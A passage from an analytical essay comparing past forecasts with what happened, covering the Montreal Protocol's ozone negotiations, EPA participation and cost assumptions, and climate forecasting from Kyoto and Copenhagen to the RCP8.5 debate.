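Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided in New York, had warned beforehand that the treaty might lose its credibility if another conference failed, and afterwards he called the result disastrous for the whole system. He may be right, but the conference's failure doesn't mean the treaty has failed. The members still declared their general support for it, and Iran was arguing its case as a member. Ten countries built their own nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2006, or about one every six years (South Africa later dismantled its six weapons). No other country has done so in the twenty years since. The nuclear world of 2020 did look much like that of 2009, as Yusuf had forecast it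 could at the end of his survey.

He added, however, that countries on the threshold would be more likely to build a bomb if they came to see the United States as hostile or as an unreliable ally. Iran has more reason than most to see it as hostile. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites, even jointly with the Soviet Union, but decided that the political and military risks were too great. The American and Israeli governments accepted such risks when they attacked Iran. The attacks may delay an Iranian bomb, but they may also persuade other governments that a country without one is easier to attack. Some analysts argued that the United States had taught this lesson by invading Iraq in 2003 and leaving North Korea alone. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, but no other new nuclear state followed.

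## Ozone depletion: a treaty that outran its own negotiators' expectations

Many nuclear forecasters exaggerated the danger, but the computer models that ozone forecasters used in the mid-1980s showed less damage than CFCs were already doing. The treaty that governments signed in 1987 was too weak to stop that damage, but within five years they had strengthened it into a near-total ban. American officials recorded at the time which countries they expected to join, how deep the cuts might go and what they would cost, so we can check their forecasts of the response in some detail.

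### From theory to treaty

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and solvents because they don't burn, corrode metal or poison people. CFCs are stable enough to drift intact through the lower atmosphere into the stratosphere, ten to fifty kilometres above the ground, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, and a further reaction frees the chlorine to do the same again, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Halons, the bromine compounds in some fire extinguishers, destroy even more ozone per kilogram. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that damages DNA. In the late 1970s the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that each 1 per cent of ozone lost would add about 4 per cent to cases of the more common, rarely fatal skin cancers.

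Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, published the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer in 1974. The United States banned CFCs as a propellant in spray cans in 1978. Two years later the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggested freezing production but didn't do so. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen about 40 per cent below its level in the 1960s. *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005) reports that American and Japanese satellites had missed the loss because their computers discarded any reading so far outside what the models predicted.

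Formal negotiations began in December 1986. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze CFC use at the 1986 level from July 1989, cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998, and froze halon use from about 1992. Governments then kept tightening it. In London in 1990 they agreed that industrialised countries would stop producing CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than ninety.

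### What people expected before the signing

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee in 2005 that when the talks began, "few gamblers would have wagered that they could succeed", and that knowledgeable observers had long thought such a treaty impossible. They had good reasons for doubt. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union all opposed controls, and Benedick's team once found an official Community instruction typed on the letterhead of a French CFC manufacturer. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a rich man's problem and needed a rich man's solution. Thirty years of measurements had shown no clear loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live.

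But Benedick was speaking eighteen years after the signing, about the main success of his career, and he didn't name anyone who had predicted in 1986 that the treaty would fail. His remark doesn't count under the rule that a forecast must predate the response.

The few dated forecasts are less gloomy. In the spring of 1981 the law professor Robert Rabin, who had just spent a year as a fellow at the EPA, wrote that the world was still "a long way from a genuine international cooperative effort". Rabin explained in *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* that cooperation mattered because the EPA had calculated that if the United States alone cut its emissions by 70 per cent, the eventual loss of ozone would fall only from 32 per cent to 26. His forecast was vague but correct, since negotiations started more than five years later.

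By September 1986 the main American industry coalition, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, had said it would accept international controls. Its roughly 500 members, which made or used CFCs, may have expected a treaty, or they may have feared an American law that would not bind their foreign competitors. Either way, the strongest domestic opponents had largely stopped opposing controls three months before the talks opened.

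The best evidence comes from May 1987. Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone*, a folder of White House papers, contains draft testimony in which Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, told senators that a strong agreement by September "appears to be within our grasp". Thomas was campaigning for the treaty, so his optimism deserves a discount. A draft paper for Reagan's cabinet is more useful, because its writers had no audience to inspire. They took the text that the chairman of the talks had circulated in April, described it as a possible emerging consensus, and attached a likely date to each step:

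| Step | Likely date, according to the May 1987 paper | Date in the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at 1986 levels | 1992 | July 1989 |
| Cut of 20 per cent | 1994 | July 1993 |
| Cut of 50 per cent | 1996 or 1998 | July 1998 |

Four months before the signing, White House staff had a good idea of what the treaty would contain. Their largest error was expecting the freeze to begin three years later than the treaty required. If the odds in December 1986 were really as bad as Benedick remembered, they had improved a great deal by the following spring.

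Benedick also said that governments later phased out CFCs faster than any negotiator in Montreal "could have dreamed possible". This is an exaggeration about the size of the cuts. His own instructions, dated November 1986, were for the American delegation to seek eventual reductions of as much as 95 per cent, though it settled for 50 per cent. The Americans didn't expect to get a full phase-out from every country so soon.

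### The EPA's assumptions of August 1988

On 1 August 1988 the EPA completed the cost-benefit study for its rules implementing the treaty. The benefit to Americans depended on how much CFC other countries kept using, so the analysts had to forecast what other governments would do, and they recorded their assumptions. By then 37 countries had signed the treaty and two had ratified it. It would take effect only once eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

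EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) calls it "unlikely that all nations of the world will participate". For developed countries other than the United States, the analysts assumed 94 per cent participation, measured as a share of CFC use, and also tested 75 and 100 per cent. Before the signing they had assumed 80 per cent, leaving out the Soviet bloc, and they raised the figure when the Soviet Union signed. For developing countries they assumed 65 per cent and tested 40 and 100. They assumed that every country that joined would comply fully. They described the participation rates as qualitative judgements and acknowledged that other assumptions were plausible.

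| | EPA, August 1988 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries taking part (excluding the US) | 94 per cent | All |
| Developing countries taking part | 65 per cent | All |
| Strictest CFC cut analysed | 80 per cent by 2003 | US production ended on 1 January 1996 |
| Compliance by members | 100 per cent | Nearly complete, with at least one large breach |

The treaty came into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date it allowed, which means that at least nine more countries had ratified it within five months of the EPA's count. More than a hundred had done so by about 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) describes it as one of the rare treaties to achieve universal ratification. (The WMO is the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency.)

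The gap between 65 and 100 per cent may look modest, but its effect was large. China and India hadn't signed by July 1988, and the EPA expected their CFC use to grow by 15 per cent a year until 1992, by 10 per cent until 2000 and by 2.5 per cent after that. Countries that stayed out would grow at half those rates, the analysts thought, because new products elsewhere would no longer need CFCs. If x is the share of a region's use that belongs to countries taking part, c is the size of the cut, and G is how many times over the outsiders' use multiplies, then

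use in 2050 ÷ use in 1986 = x(1 − c) + (1 − x)G

At half the expected growth rates, G for China and India comes to about 4.2. With the 1986 level set at 100, the EPA's assumptions give the following figures for their combined use in 2050:

| | 65 per cent take part | Everyone takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Cut of 50 per cent | 181 | 50 |
| Cut of 80 per cent | 162 | 20 |

If a third of the region stays out, making the treaty much stricter lowers the total only from 181 to 162, because growing use outside the treaty outweighs the cuts. Bringing in the whole region lowers the total from 181 to 50 without changing the rules. The EPA's low expectation of participation by developing countries therefore affected its forecast for the region more than its range of possible cuts did. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

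Besides no controls, the EPA's analysts considered seven options for cuts, none deeper than 80 per cent. People don't usually leave an outcome they think likely off such a list, which suggests the analysts didn't expect deeper cuts, although a list of options isn't a prediction and the head of their own agency had called for a 95 per cent cut a few years earlier. They did test 100 per cent participation, which is what happened, but they had no scenario for a complete ban.

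The omission looked odd within eight weeks. In late September 1988 Thomas called for a complete phase-out of CFCs, according to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). He cited a report by an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, whose measurements showed more ozone loss than the models had predicted. That report had come out in March, and the EPA's analysts had stated in August that they hadn't taken it into account. By July 1989, when the treaty's own expert panels had prepared their first reports for its members, UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) included a CFC phase-out among the options. (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme, which hosted the negotiations.)

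The actual deadline came seven years before the one in the EPA's most demanding scenario, and the cut was complete. Ben Lieberman's *The High Cost of Cool*, written shortly before the deadline, reported that American law limited CFC production to 25 per cent of the 1986 level in 1994 and 1995 and ended it after that.

### The no-controls baseline

The EPA also projected that without regulation, use of CFCs and halons, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys, would rise from about one billion kilograms in 1986 to over seven billion in 2050. At least half the ozone layer would be gone by the end of the twenty-first century. Americans born before 2075 would suffer about 178 million extra cases of the more common skin cancers and 3.7 million extra deaths from skin cancer of all kinds.

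None of this came close to happening. UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) reports that countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned ozone-depleting substances. It would be a mistake, however, to count the seven billion kilograms as a failed prediction, since it was a baseline scenario of the purest kind. The analysts even wrote that actual use would fall below it as soon as people began to contemplate regulation, because companies would stop inventing new uses for CFCs. (They attached a similar caveat to their carbon dioxide projection.)

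We can't check the baseline against a world without the treaty, but changes in the growth forecasts show how uncertain it was. In 1980 researchers at the RAND Corporation expected American production to grow by 7 per cent a year over the following decade. By 1987 the EPA was using 2.5 per cent for policy tests. Then trade statistics showed American production of the two main CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, growing by 11 and 14 per cent in a single year, and the analysts raised their short-term rate to 3.75 per cent. Over the 64 years from 1986 to 2050, growth of 2.5 per cent a year multiplies use by about five, while 7 per cent would multiply it by about 76. Nobody proposed extending the higher rate that far, but the comparison shows how much a long baseline depends on the assumed growth rate.

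### What the phase-out would cost

Governments decide whether to act partly based on the expected cost, so a mistaken cost forecast can lead to a mistaken forecast of what they will do. It is about half true that industry and officials exaggerated the cost of protecting the ozone layer, which is the usual account and the one Benedick gives.

James Hammitt, who had worked on CFC forecasts for the EPA at RAND in the mid-1980s, later compared predicted and realised costs in the United States in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000). He looked at marginal cost, the cost of the last and most expensive kilogram that users had to give up. Market prices are a fairly good measure of this, because when a government caps the supply of a chemical, its price rises until everyone who can switch for less than the increase has done so, and the remaining users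 pay the increase to avoid switching.

Cost estimates from May 1986, before the treaty, proved much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12 but slightly too low for CFC-113, a solvent that electronics firms used to clean circuit boards. Estimates from August 1988, the month of the EPA's analysis, appear to have been too low. This apparent shift from pessimism to optimism about the main chemicals, in a little over two years, fits poorly with the idea that people always overestimate the cost of regulation. However, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) found overestimates twice as common as underestimates.

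Other forecasts of the total bill varied enormously, partly because they covered different things:

- In May 1987 an EPA official's draft testimony put the cost of a freeze on CFC-11 and CFC-12 at around $200 million up to 2000, and of a 30 per cent cut at around $700 million.
- In December 1987 the director of the industry alliance predicted that the new rules would double the price of CFCs and cost industry $5.5 billion by 2010, according to Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.
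- Shortly before the 1996 deadline, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which published Lieberman's critical study, put the cost of the full phase-out at $44.5 to $99.4 billion over ten years for refrigeration and air conditioning alone.

Hammitt's results say nothing directly about these totals. They do suggest that the lowest figures deserve as much suspicion as the highest.

### What the forecasters missed

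In February and April 1987 the EPA convened chemists, engineers and toxicologists from four countries to assess replacements for CFCs. They concluded that the obstacle was commercial, because new chemicals would cost several times as much as CFCs and nobody would build a factory to make them unless governments restricted CFCs. The panel expected substitutes to be on sale within six years once regulation had raised the price of CFCs enough. That was a good forecast, compatible with a ban in 1996, but it covered only replacement chemicals, and many companies found that they didn't need one. Benedick recalls that Nortel, IBM and Motorola redesigned their manufacturing to do without CFCs. AT&T announced a circuit-board cleaner made from citrus fruit, for a use in which people had thought CFC-113 hard to replace.

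The treaty's trade sanctions barred members from importing CFCs from countries outside it, and later restricted exports to those countries as well. Each country that joined left outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers, which gave them more reason to join too. American officials knew about the proposed sanctions in May 1987, when the White House paper reported wide agreement on a ban on bulk imports. The EPA's analysts also noted that trade restrictions might influence outsiders, but gave them little weight. The analysts could not have counted on the fund that richer members later set up, in 1990, to help poorer ones pay for the change. That fund probably did as much as the sanctions to bring in China and India.

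The April 1987 text already provided for scientific reviews every four years from 1990 and for votes on further cuts, up to the elimination of CFCs. A forecaster who took the 50 per cent cut as the final outcome was ignoring this procedure. The EPA's analysts treated the cut as final because their job was to assess a particular set of rules. Anyone who uses their figures to forecast what governments would do also leaves out the possibility of further cuts.

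In December 1987 Thomas said that if countries carried out the treaty, he didn't expect ozone loss "beyond the natural variance". He had once wanted a 95 per cent cut, but the Los Angeles Times reported that new research had convinced him 50 per cent would be enough. Two months earlier, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows had warned that chlorine in the atmosphere would probably rise by another 25 per cent even if everyone complied, and that signing was "no guarantee of action" (Meadows 1987).

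Meadows was right about the treaty as written, but her worry about action, though reasonable, proved unnecessary. Thomas's forecast failed within months. The Ozone Trends Panel reported in March 1988 that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already declined between 1969 and 1986. Scientists established that CFCs and halons caused the Antarctic hole, and that stabilising chlorine at its level of about three parts per billion would make the hole permanent. Ending it required returning chlorine to two parts per billion, which the treaty's 50 per cent cut could not achieve.

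Thomas overestimated the effect of the 1987 treaty, while the EPA's analysts underestimated the stringency of what would follow, and both errors came from underestimating the danger. Part of the surprisingly strong response was a reaction to surprisingly bad news, and a forecaster who had known the news in advance would have expected stronger action. Only the rest of the response, whatever its size, counts as evidence that people misjudged governments. Participation is the clearest example, since developing countries that had shown little interest in the problem joined once the treaty offered them money and threatened their trade.

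Even a mistaken warning could speed up government action. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline up to the end of 1995 after NASA warned of severe ozone loss over the far north. Lieberman points out that NASA admitted a few months later that the prediction was mistaken, but the new deadline stayed.

*Global environmental politics: Lessons from Montreal*, an article from the early 1990s, grants that the negotiations worked but observes that governments may have begun them too late to prevent serious and irreversible damage. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the treaty. Governments acted sooner than people had expected but later than the chemistry required, so anyone forecasting the timing of a response has to specify which standard they are using.

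### Was the problem unusually easy?

A sceptic can fairly object that success on ozone is weak evidence about harder problems. Five companies made all the CFCs in the United States, so the government had only five companies' records to check. CFCs were also a small part of the price of a car or a refrigerator. The benefits were so large that a country could gain from acting even if others contributed little. The EPA valued the skin cancers that Americans would avoid at $1.4 to $3.5 trillion, depending on the option, while the industry estimated its own costs up to 2010 at $5.5 billion. Although these figures cover different periods, they suggest that the benefits were hundreds of times larger than the costs.

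Much of this could have been known in advance. The panel of chemists told the EPA in early 1987 that the technical barriers were low, and the agency's engineers listed over 600 ways to reduce use. A careful forecaster that spring would have had reason to expect stronger action than on most environmental problems, and the White House staff more or less expected it.

But ozone depletion had not looked easy to solve six years earlier. In 1980 RAND's researchers concluded that no technical standard feasible at the time could reduce CFC use in car air conditioners or building insulation, two of the most important uses. Rabin thought that in many fields CFCs had a competitive edge that "they are not about to lose". The problem became easier partly because the prospect of regulation gave companies a reason to look for alternatives. Anyone who judges a problem's difficulty by the alternatives available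 before regulation will therefore tend to overestimate that difficulty.

Ozone also met several of the conditions under which Schubert expects real sleepwalking. The danger was uncertain, invisible and decades away, most governments were indifferent to it, and each country could hope that others would pay. Officials in Reagan's administration who opposed controls suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Governments acted anyway. Ozone clearly didn't meet the last condition on Schubert's list, because the problem proved technically easier than people first thought, and this seems to have mattered more than the other conditions. One success can't show how much more, and it would be rash to expect governments to act as quickly where no affordable substitute exists.

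### Breaches, leaks and recovery

The EPA's assumption that members would comply fully was slightly too optimistic. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers later traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again by 2019, after the findings became public and the Chinese government began closing illegal plants. Factories can cheat even when their country belongs to the treaty, but outsiders can detect cheating on this scale by measuring the air, which isn't true of most treaties.

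A larger problem now comes from emissions that the treaty allows. It exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) argues that these emissions are holding back recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the emissions and spacecraft debris could together delay recovery by as much as a decade, into the 2070s. Such a delay would mean that forecasts had again overestimated the treaty's effect, this time because of a technical assumption that governments could have revised.

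Some of the substitutes also turned out to be harmful. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many CFCs, do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali to reduce them too. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), scientists estimate that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

Every four years the WMO and UNEP publish an official assessment of the ozone layer. The last complete one, from 2022, projected that under current policies ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The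 2026 ozone hole was the largest in a decade, reaching 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026) attributed the greater loss to the weather and said that long-term recovery was still on track.

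## Climate change: hopes for treaties and scenarios without policy

The EPA analysts who projected CFC use in 1988 also needed a projection for carbon dioxide, which partly offsets the ozone loss that CFCs cause. In their middle case, its concentration in the air rose from 350 parts per million (ppm) in 1985 to 772 ppm in 2100, and by 5.9 ppm a year after that. They wrote that such growth was "unlikely if society becomes concerned" about the greenhouse effect. They had written much the same about CFCs, and within two years the industrialised countries agreed to stop making the chemicals.

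Society became concerned about carbon dioxide too. Governments agreed climate treaties in 1992, 1997 and 2015. The concentration still rose slightly faster than the analysts had projected:

| Year | EPA projection of 1988 (ppm) | Measured at Mauna Loa, Hawaii (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 350 | 346 |
| 2000 | 366 | 370 |
| 2025 | 422 | 427 |

The analysts started about 4 ppm too high and projected a rise of 72 ppm over the forty years, while the actual rise was 81 ppm. Almost all of the difference arose before 2000. After that, they projected a rise of 56 ppm, and the measured rise was 57 ppm. Their projection, which included no climate policy, came within about 1 per cent of the actual concentration 37 years later.

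The analysts may have underestimated economic growth, particularly in China, and policy may still have offset some of the extra emissions. Their remark about a concerned society also applied to the long run, and it could yet come true. To match the projection, carbon dioxide would have to rise by 3.4 ppm a year from 2025 to 2050, compared with an average of about 2.6 ppm a year over the past decade. But a reader in 1988 who expected concern to work as quickly on carbon dioxide as on CFCs would have been badly wrong.

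### From Montreal to Kyoto

Many people expected something like that, and diplomats deliberately copied the ozone talks. They planned a general treaty first, then a protocol with binding cuts, with panels of scientists advising throughout. Benedick recalls that in the summer of 1987, while preparing for the last round in Montreal, he suggested that the United States propose a formal international body to assess climate science. Some Reagan administration officials who usually opposed environmental measures liked the idea because they thought it would give governments more control over the science. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) the following year.

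In June 1988 a conference of scientists and officials in Toronto called for the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 20 per cent from their 1988 level by 2005. By 2005, emissions from fossil fuels had risen by about a third. The Toronto target was a demand, so, like the atomic control plans of 1946, it is weak evidence of what its supporters expected. But it must have looked modest less than a year after governments had agreed to halve their use of CFCs.

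The 1992 treaty set industrialised countries the aim of returning their emissions to the 1990 level by 2000. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 bound them to an average of about 5 per cent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012, but set no limits for China, India or other developing countries. Five months earlier the US Senate had voted 95–0 that the United States should not sign an agreement of that kind, which gave forecasters an unusually clear signal. President Clinton's government signed the protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

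The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States, and the countries that stayed in met their targets as a group. They were helped considerably by the collapse of Soviet-era industry, which had cut emissions in eastern Europe before the protocol existed. People who predicted in 1988 that governments would sign a binding climate treaty were right that it would happen, but wrong to expect it to be as strict and effective as the ozone treaty.

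The Montreal Protocol was written to protect the ozone layer, but it also limited warming because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2007, the atmospheric scientist Guus Velders and his colleagues calculated that it had already limited warming far more than Kyoto's first round of targets would if every country met them.

### Betting on Copenhagen and Congress

In December 2007, as governments began negotiating a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, the Irish prediction market Intrade opened contracts on the outcome, designed with economists at the London School of Economics. Each contract paid a fixed sum if a stated event happened and nothing if it didn't, so its price as a percentage of that sum was roughly the probability that traders gave the event. According to VoxEU's *Climate change negotiations PLC?*, the contracts covered which countries would take part in a new agreement and how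 strict their targets would be, including whether the United States would accept a target above 10 per cent by December 2009.

That was the date of the Copenhagen summit, where governments meant to complete a new binding treaty. *The Copenhagen Prediction Market* describes another market, which CEEM, a research centre at the University of New South Wales, ran during the two weeks of the summit. The centre recruited participants at the conference and offered to offset the winners' emissions. The contracts covered details such as whether negotiators would set a deadline for a legally binding agreement (CEEM, 2011).

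The summit produced no binding treaty. *No legally binding agreement on climate change reached at UN summit* (JURIST, 2009) reported that 192 countries agreed to "take note" of a voluntary accord drafted by the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa. The accord included a goal of keeping warming below 2°C and blank annexes where countries could enter pledges.

The European carbon market gives a rough idea of how surprising this was. Power stations and factories in the European Union need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and a strong treaty would probably have made permits scarcer and more expensive. The price fell from €13.58 on the last Friday of the summit to €12.41 on the Monday after it, according to *EU CO2 Emissions Price Drop Due To Failure In Copenhagen* (2009), a blog post from a seller of carbon offsets. If *p* is the probability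 that traders still gave a binding treaty on the Friday, and nothing else moved the price, then

fall in price = *p* × (permit price after success − permit price after failure)

The fall was €1.17. If traders thought that success would make a permit worth €5 more than failure would, *p* was 23 per cent. If they thought the difference was only €2.50, *p* was 47 per cent. We can't tell from the calculation which difference they expected, but the fall suggests that people with money at stake still thought the summit might succeed. Permits had lost 14 per cent since the conference began, so traders had probably lost some of their hope before the last day.

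Better figures survive for the American climate bill of the same year. The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped national emissions and let companies trade permits, an arrangement known as cap-and-trade. The House of Representatives passed it in June 2009. These are the odds that traders gave to a cap-and-trade law:

| Date of forecast | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| During 2009 | 47 per cent | End of 2009 |
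| Summer 2009 (high point) | 59 per cent | End of 2010 |
| 24 July 2009 | 20 per cent | End of 2009 |
| 24 July 2009 | 50 per cent | End of 2010 |
| Late January 2010 | 12.7 per cent | End of 2010 |
| 8 February 2010 | 16.9 per cent | End of 2010 |
| 8 February 2010 | 25 per cent | End of 2011 |

The July figures come from Legal Planet's *Cap-and-Trade* (2009), the first from The New Republic, and the rest from Grist (2010). Senate leaders abandoned the effort in July 2010, and no such law passed by any of the deadlines.

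One failure doesn't refute a forecast of 50 per cent. The usual way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The summer high of 59 per cent scores 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50 per cent. The February price of 16.9 per cent scores 0.03. Traders were too hopeful for a few months and then corrected themselves well before the end.

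They also followed events closely. *The Course of Climate Legislation, in Graphs* (2009) reports that the price fell in May, when the bill looked stuck in committee, recovered until the House vote, and dropped sharply once the Senate postponed its work. The two prices of February 2010 imply that traders gave the bill about a 10 per cent chance of passing in 2011 if it failed in 2010 (8.1 of the remaining 83.1 points). The New Republic's writer correctly bet against the bill at 47 per cent because a colleague doubted that Congress would go that far in 2009.

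The contract's ambiguous wording is a reason not to rely too heavily on these prices. Legal Planet pointed out that it might have covered a trading system that the EPA set up under existing law. Still, the prices do seem to have contained real information. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, found that oil futures fell when the odds of the bill rose, as would be expected if oil producers thought they would sell less later and so wanted to sell more at once.

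In Paris in 2015, governments gave up on negotiating binding cuts and let each country set its own pledge. Nearly every country joined the agreement. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, so forecasters needed to predict both whether it would join and how long it would stay.

### The four scenarios of 1990

The disappointments over treaties suggest that people expected too much. Long-range emission scenarios seem to suggest the opposite, because emissions have mostly been lower than the baselines.

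The IPCC's first report, in 1990, contained four scenarios. Scenario A, "business as usual", assumed that energy would come largely from coal, that efficiency would improve only modestly, that deforestation would continue and that only some countries would take part in the Montreal Protocol on ozone. In Scenario B, countries moved towards natural gas, used energy much more efficiently, reversed deforestation and all took part in the protocol. Scenarios C and D added a shift to renewable and nuclear energy, after 2050 in C and before 2050 in D. The IPCC's best estimate of warming was about 0.3°C a decade under A, 0.2°C under B and roughly 0.1°C under C and D.

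The world has since warmed by a little over 0.2°C a decade, close to the rate in Scenario B, although governments did not do most of what Scenario B assumed. They didn't reverse deforestation, and China burned enormous amounts of coal. But every country joined the ozone treaty, and governments then tightened it well beyond what Scenario B required. Scenario A had underestimated participation, as the EPA had. The IPCC's first baseline therefore underestimated the institutional response most clearly on ozone.

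Carbon dioxide also rose more slowly than in Scenario A, which put the concentration somewhat above 415 ppm by 2016, when the measured value was 404. A straight line between the EPA's figures for 2000 and 2025 gives about 402 ppm for 2016. These two projections without climate policy were made only two years apart, yet they lie on either side of the measured value and differ by more than the policy effect we would like to measure with them. Climate policy seems to have achieved nothing if the EPA's projection is the baseline, while under Scenario A something kept more than 10 ppm of carbon dioxide out of the air, though that may have been the Soviet collapse as much as any policy.

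### The argument over RCP8.5

The baseline that caused the most trouble, RCP8.5, came later. It was the highest of the four representative concentration pathways (RCPs) that the IPCC used for its fifth report, each named after its forcing in 2100. RCP8.5 reaches 8.5 watts per square metre and leads to 4 or 5°C of warming. It assumes a large population, slow income growth and little improvement in energy efficiency, and it requires a huge expansion of coal.

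Researchers chose the 8.5 in RCP8.5 because it stood at the 90th percentile of the scenarios published by 2007. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains that nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely. Ten modelling teams might each publish an extreme case because it is extreme, so the percentile did not give RCP8.5 a 10 per cent probability, or any other.

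Scientists often compared model runs on the highest path, RCP8.5, with runs on a low one, which gave readers the impression that RCP8.5 was what would happen without climate policy. In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather, who led the study of past temperature projections, and the climate researcher Glen Peters objected to this in the journal *Nature*. They wrote that emissions from fossil fuels were already below RCP8.5 and that the gap would widen. They thought paths leading to about 3°C of warming were more realistic baselines.

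Two well-known climate scientists were unimpressed by the argument against the phrase "business as usual", for reasons that had little to do with the emission figures. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Michael Mann complained that a *Wall Street Journal* article highly dismissive of rapid emission cuts had relied on an earlier piece by Hausfather that made the same argument. Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's climate modelling institute, wrote on the scientists' blog RealClimate (2020) that dropping the phrase would be fine but not very substantive. He offered a scale for judging such complaints, from rewriting every paper from scratch to editing a sentence or two.

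Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that its total emissions to date were within 1 per cent of the historical total, and argued that it remained useful for estimating physical risk in the next few decades. After Hausfather and Peters objected, the three defended it again in their *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020), whose subtitle calls RCP8.5 neither problematic nor misleading.

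The match in cumulative emissions is real, but cumulative totals respond slowly to a change of direction. If annual emissions drift steadily away from a flat projection until they are 10 per cent below it, the total over the whole period is only 5 per cent lower, and a few years earlier the difference would hardly show. Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, add that the match up to 2050 depends on assuming much higher emissions from land use than any of the newer IPCC scenarios contain. For physical risk, where total carbon dioxide matters more than its source, Schwalm's group have a reasonable case for using RCP8.5 in the near term. As a forecast of what governments and energy companies will do this century, RCP8.5 looks poor. By 2021 the IPCC itself described the likelihood of such high emissions as low.

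### Economic growth, policy and the baselines

If emissions have fallen below the baselines, it is tempting to credit climate policy and conclude that modellers expected too little of governments. Burgess and his colleagues tested what caused the gap. They used an identity named after the Japanese economist Yoichi Kaya:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

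The growth rates of the four factors add up almost exactly to the growth rate of emissions, so an error in an emissions forecast can be traced to the factors that caused it. Climate policy works mainly on the last two factors, by getting countries to use energy more efficiently or switch to cleaner sources. Errors in the first two mostly come from misjudging population and economic growth.

The researchers compared the growth of each factor between 2005 and 2017 with the baselines in two IPCC collections, one for the fifth report and a newer one for the sixth. Emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 83 per cent of the older baselines and 73 per cent of the newer ones, mainly because incomes grew more slowly than modellers had expected. The modellers were quite accurate about population and, for the world as a whole, about energy per unit of income. In almost every region, they expected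 slightly too much carbon dioxide per unit of energy, which is the factor that cleaner energy would reduce.

The financial crisis explains some of the error in incomes, but only in some regions. When the researchers removed 2008 and 2009, the error nearly vanished in rich countries and shrank considerably in the former Soviet Union, but it barely changed in Asia, Africa or Latin America. Incomes are also unlikely to catch up with the baselines soon. If a baseline overestimated growth by one percentage point a year for fifteen years, the economy would then have to grow three-quarters of a point a year faster than the baseline for twenty years to close the gap.

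So emissions from 2005 to 2017 were lower than projected mostly because modellers misjudged the economy. This is little evidence that they underestimated governments, since they had been told to leave new climate policy out of these scenarios. The next two decades may be different. Burgess and his colleagues also compared the baselines with projections by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes the best-known energy forecasts. The IEA expected much less coal use than the baselines did and a faster fall in carbon dioxide per unit of energy. Both policy and technology can cause these changes.

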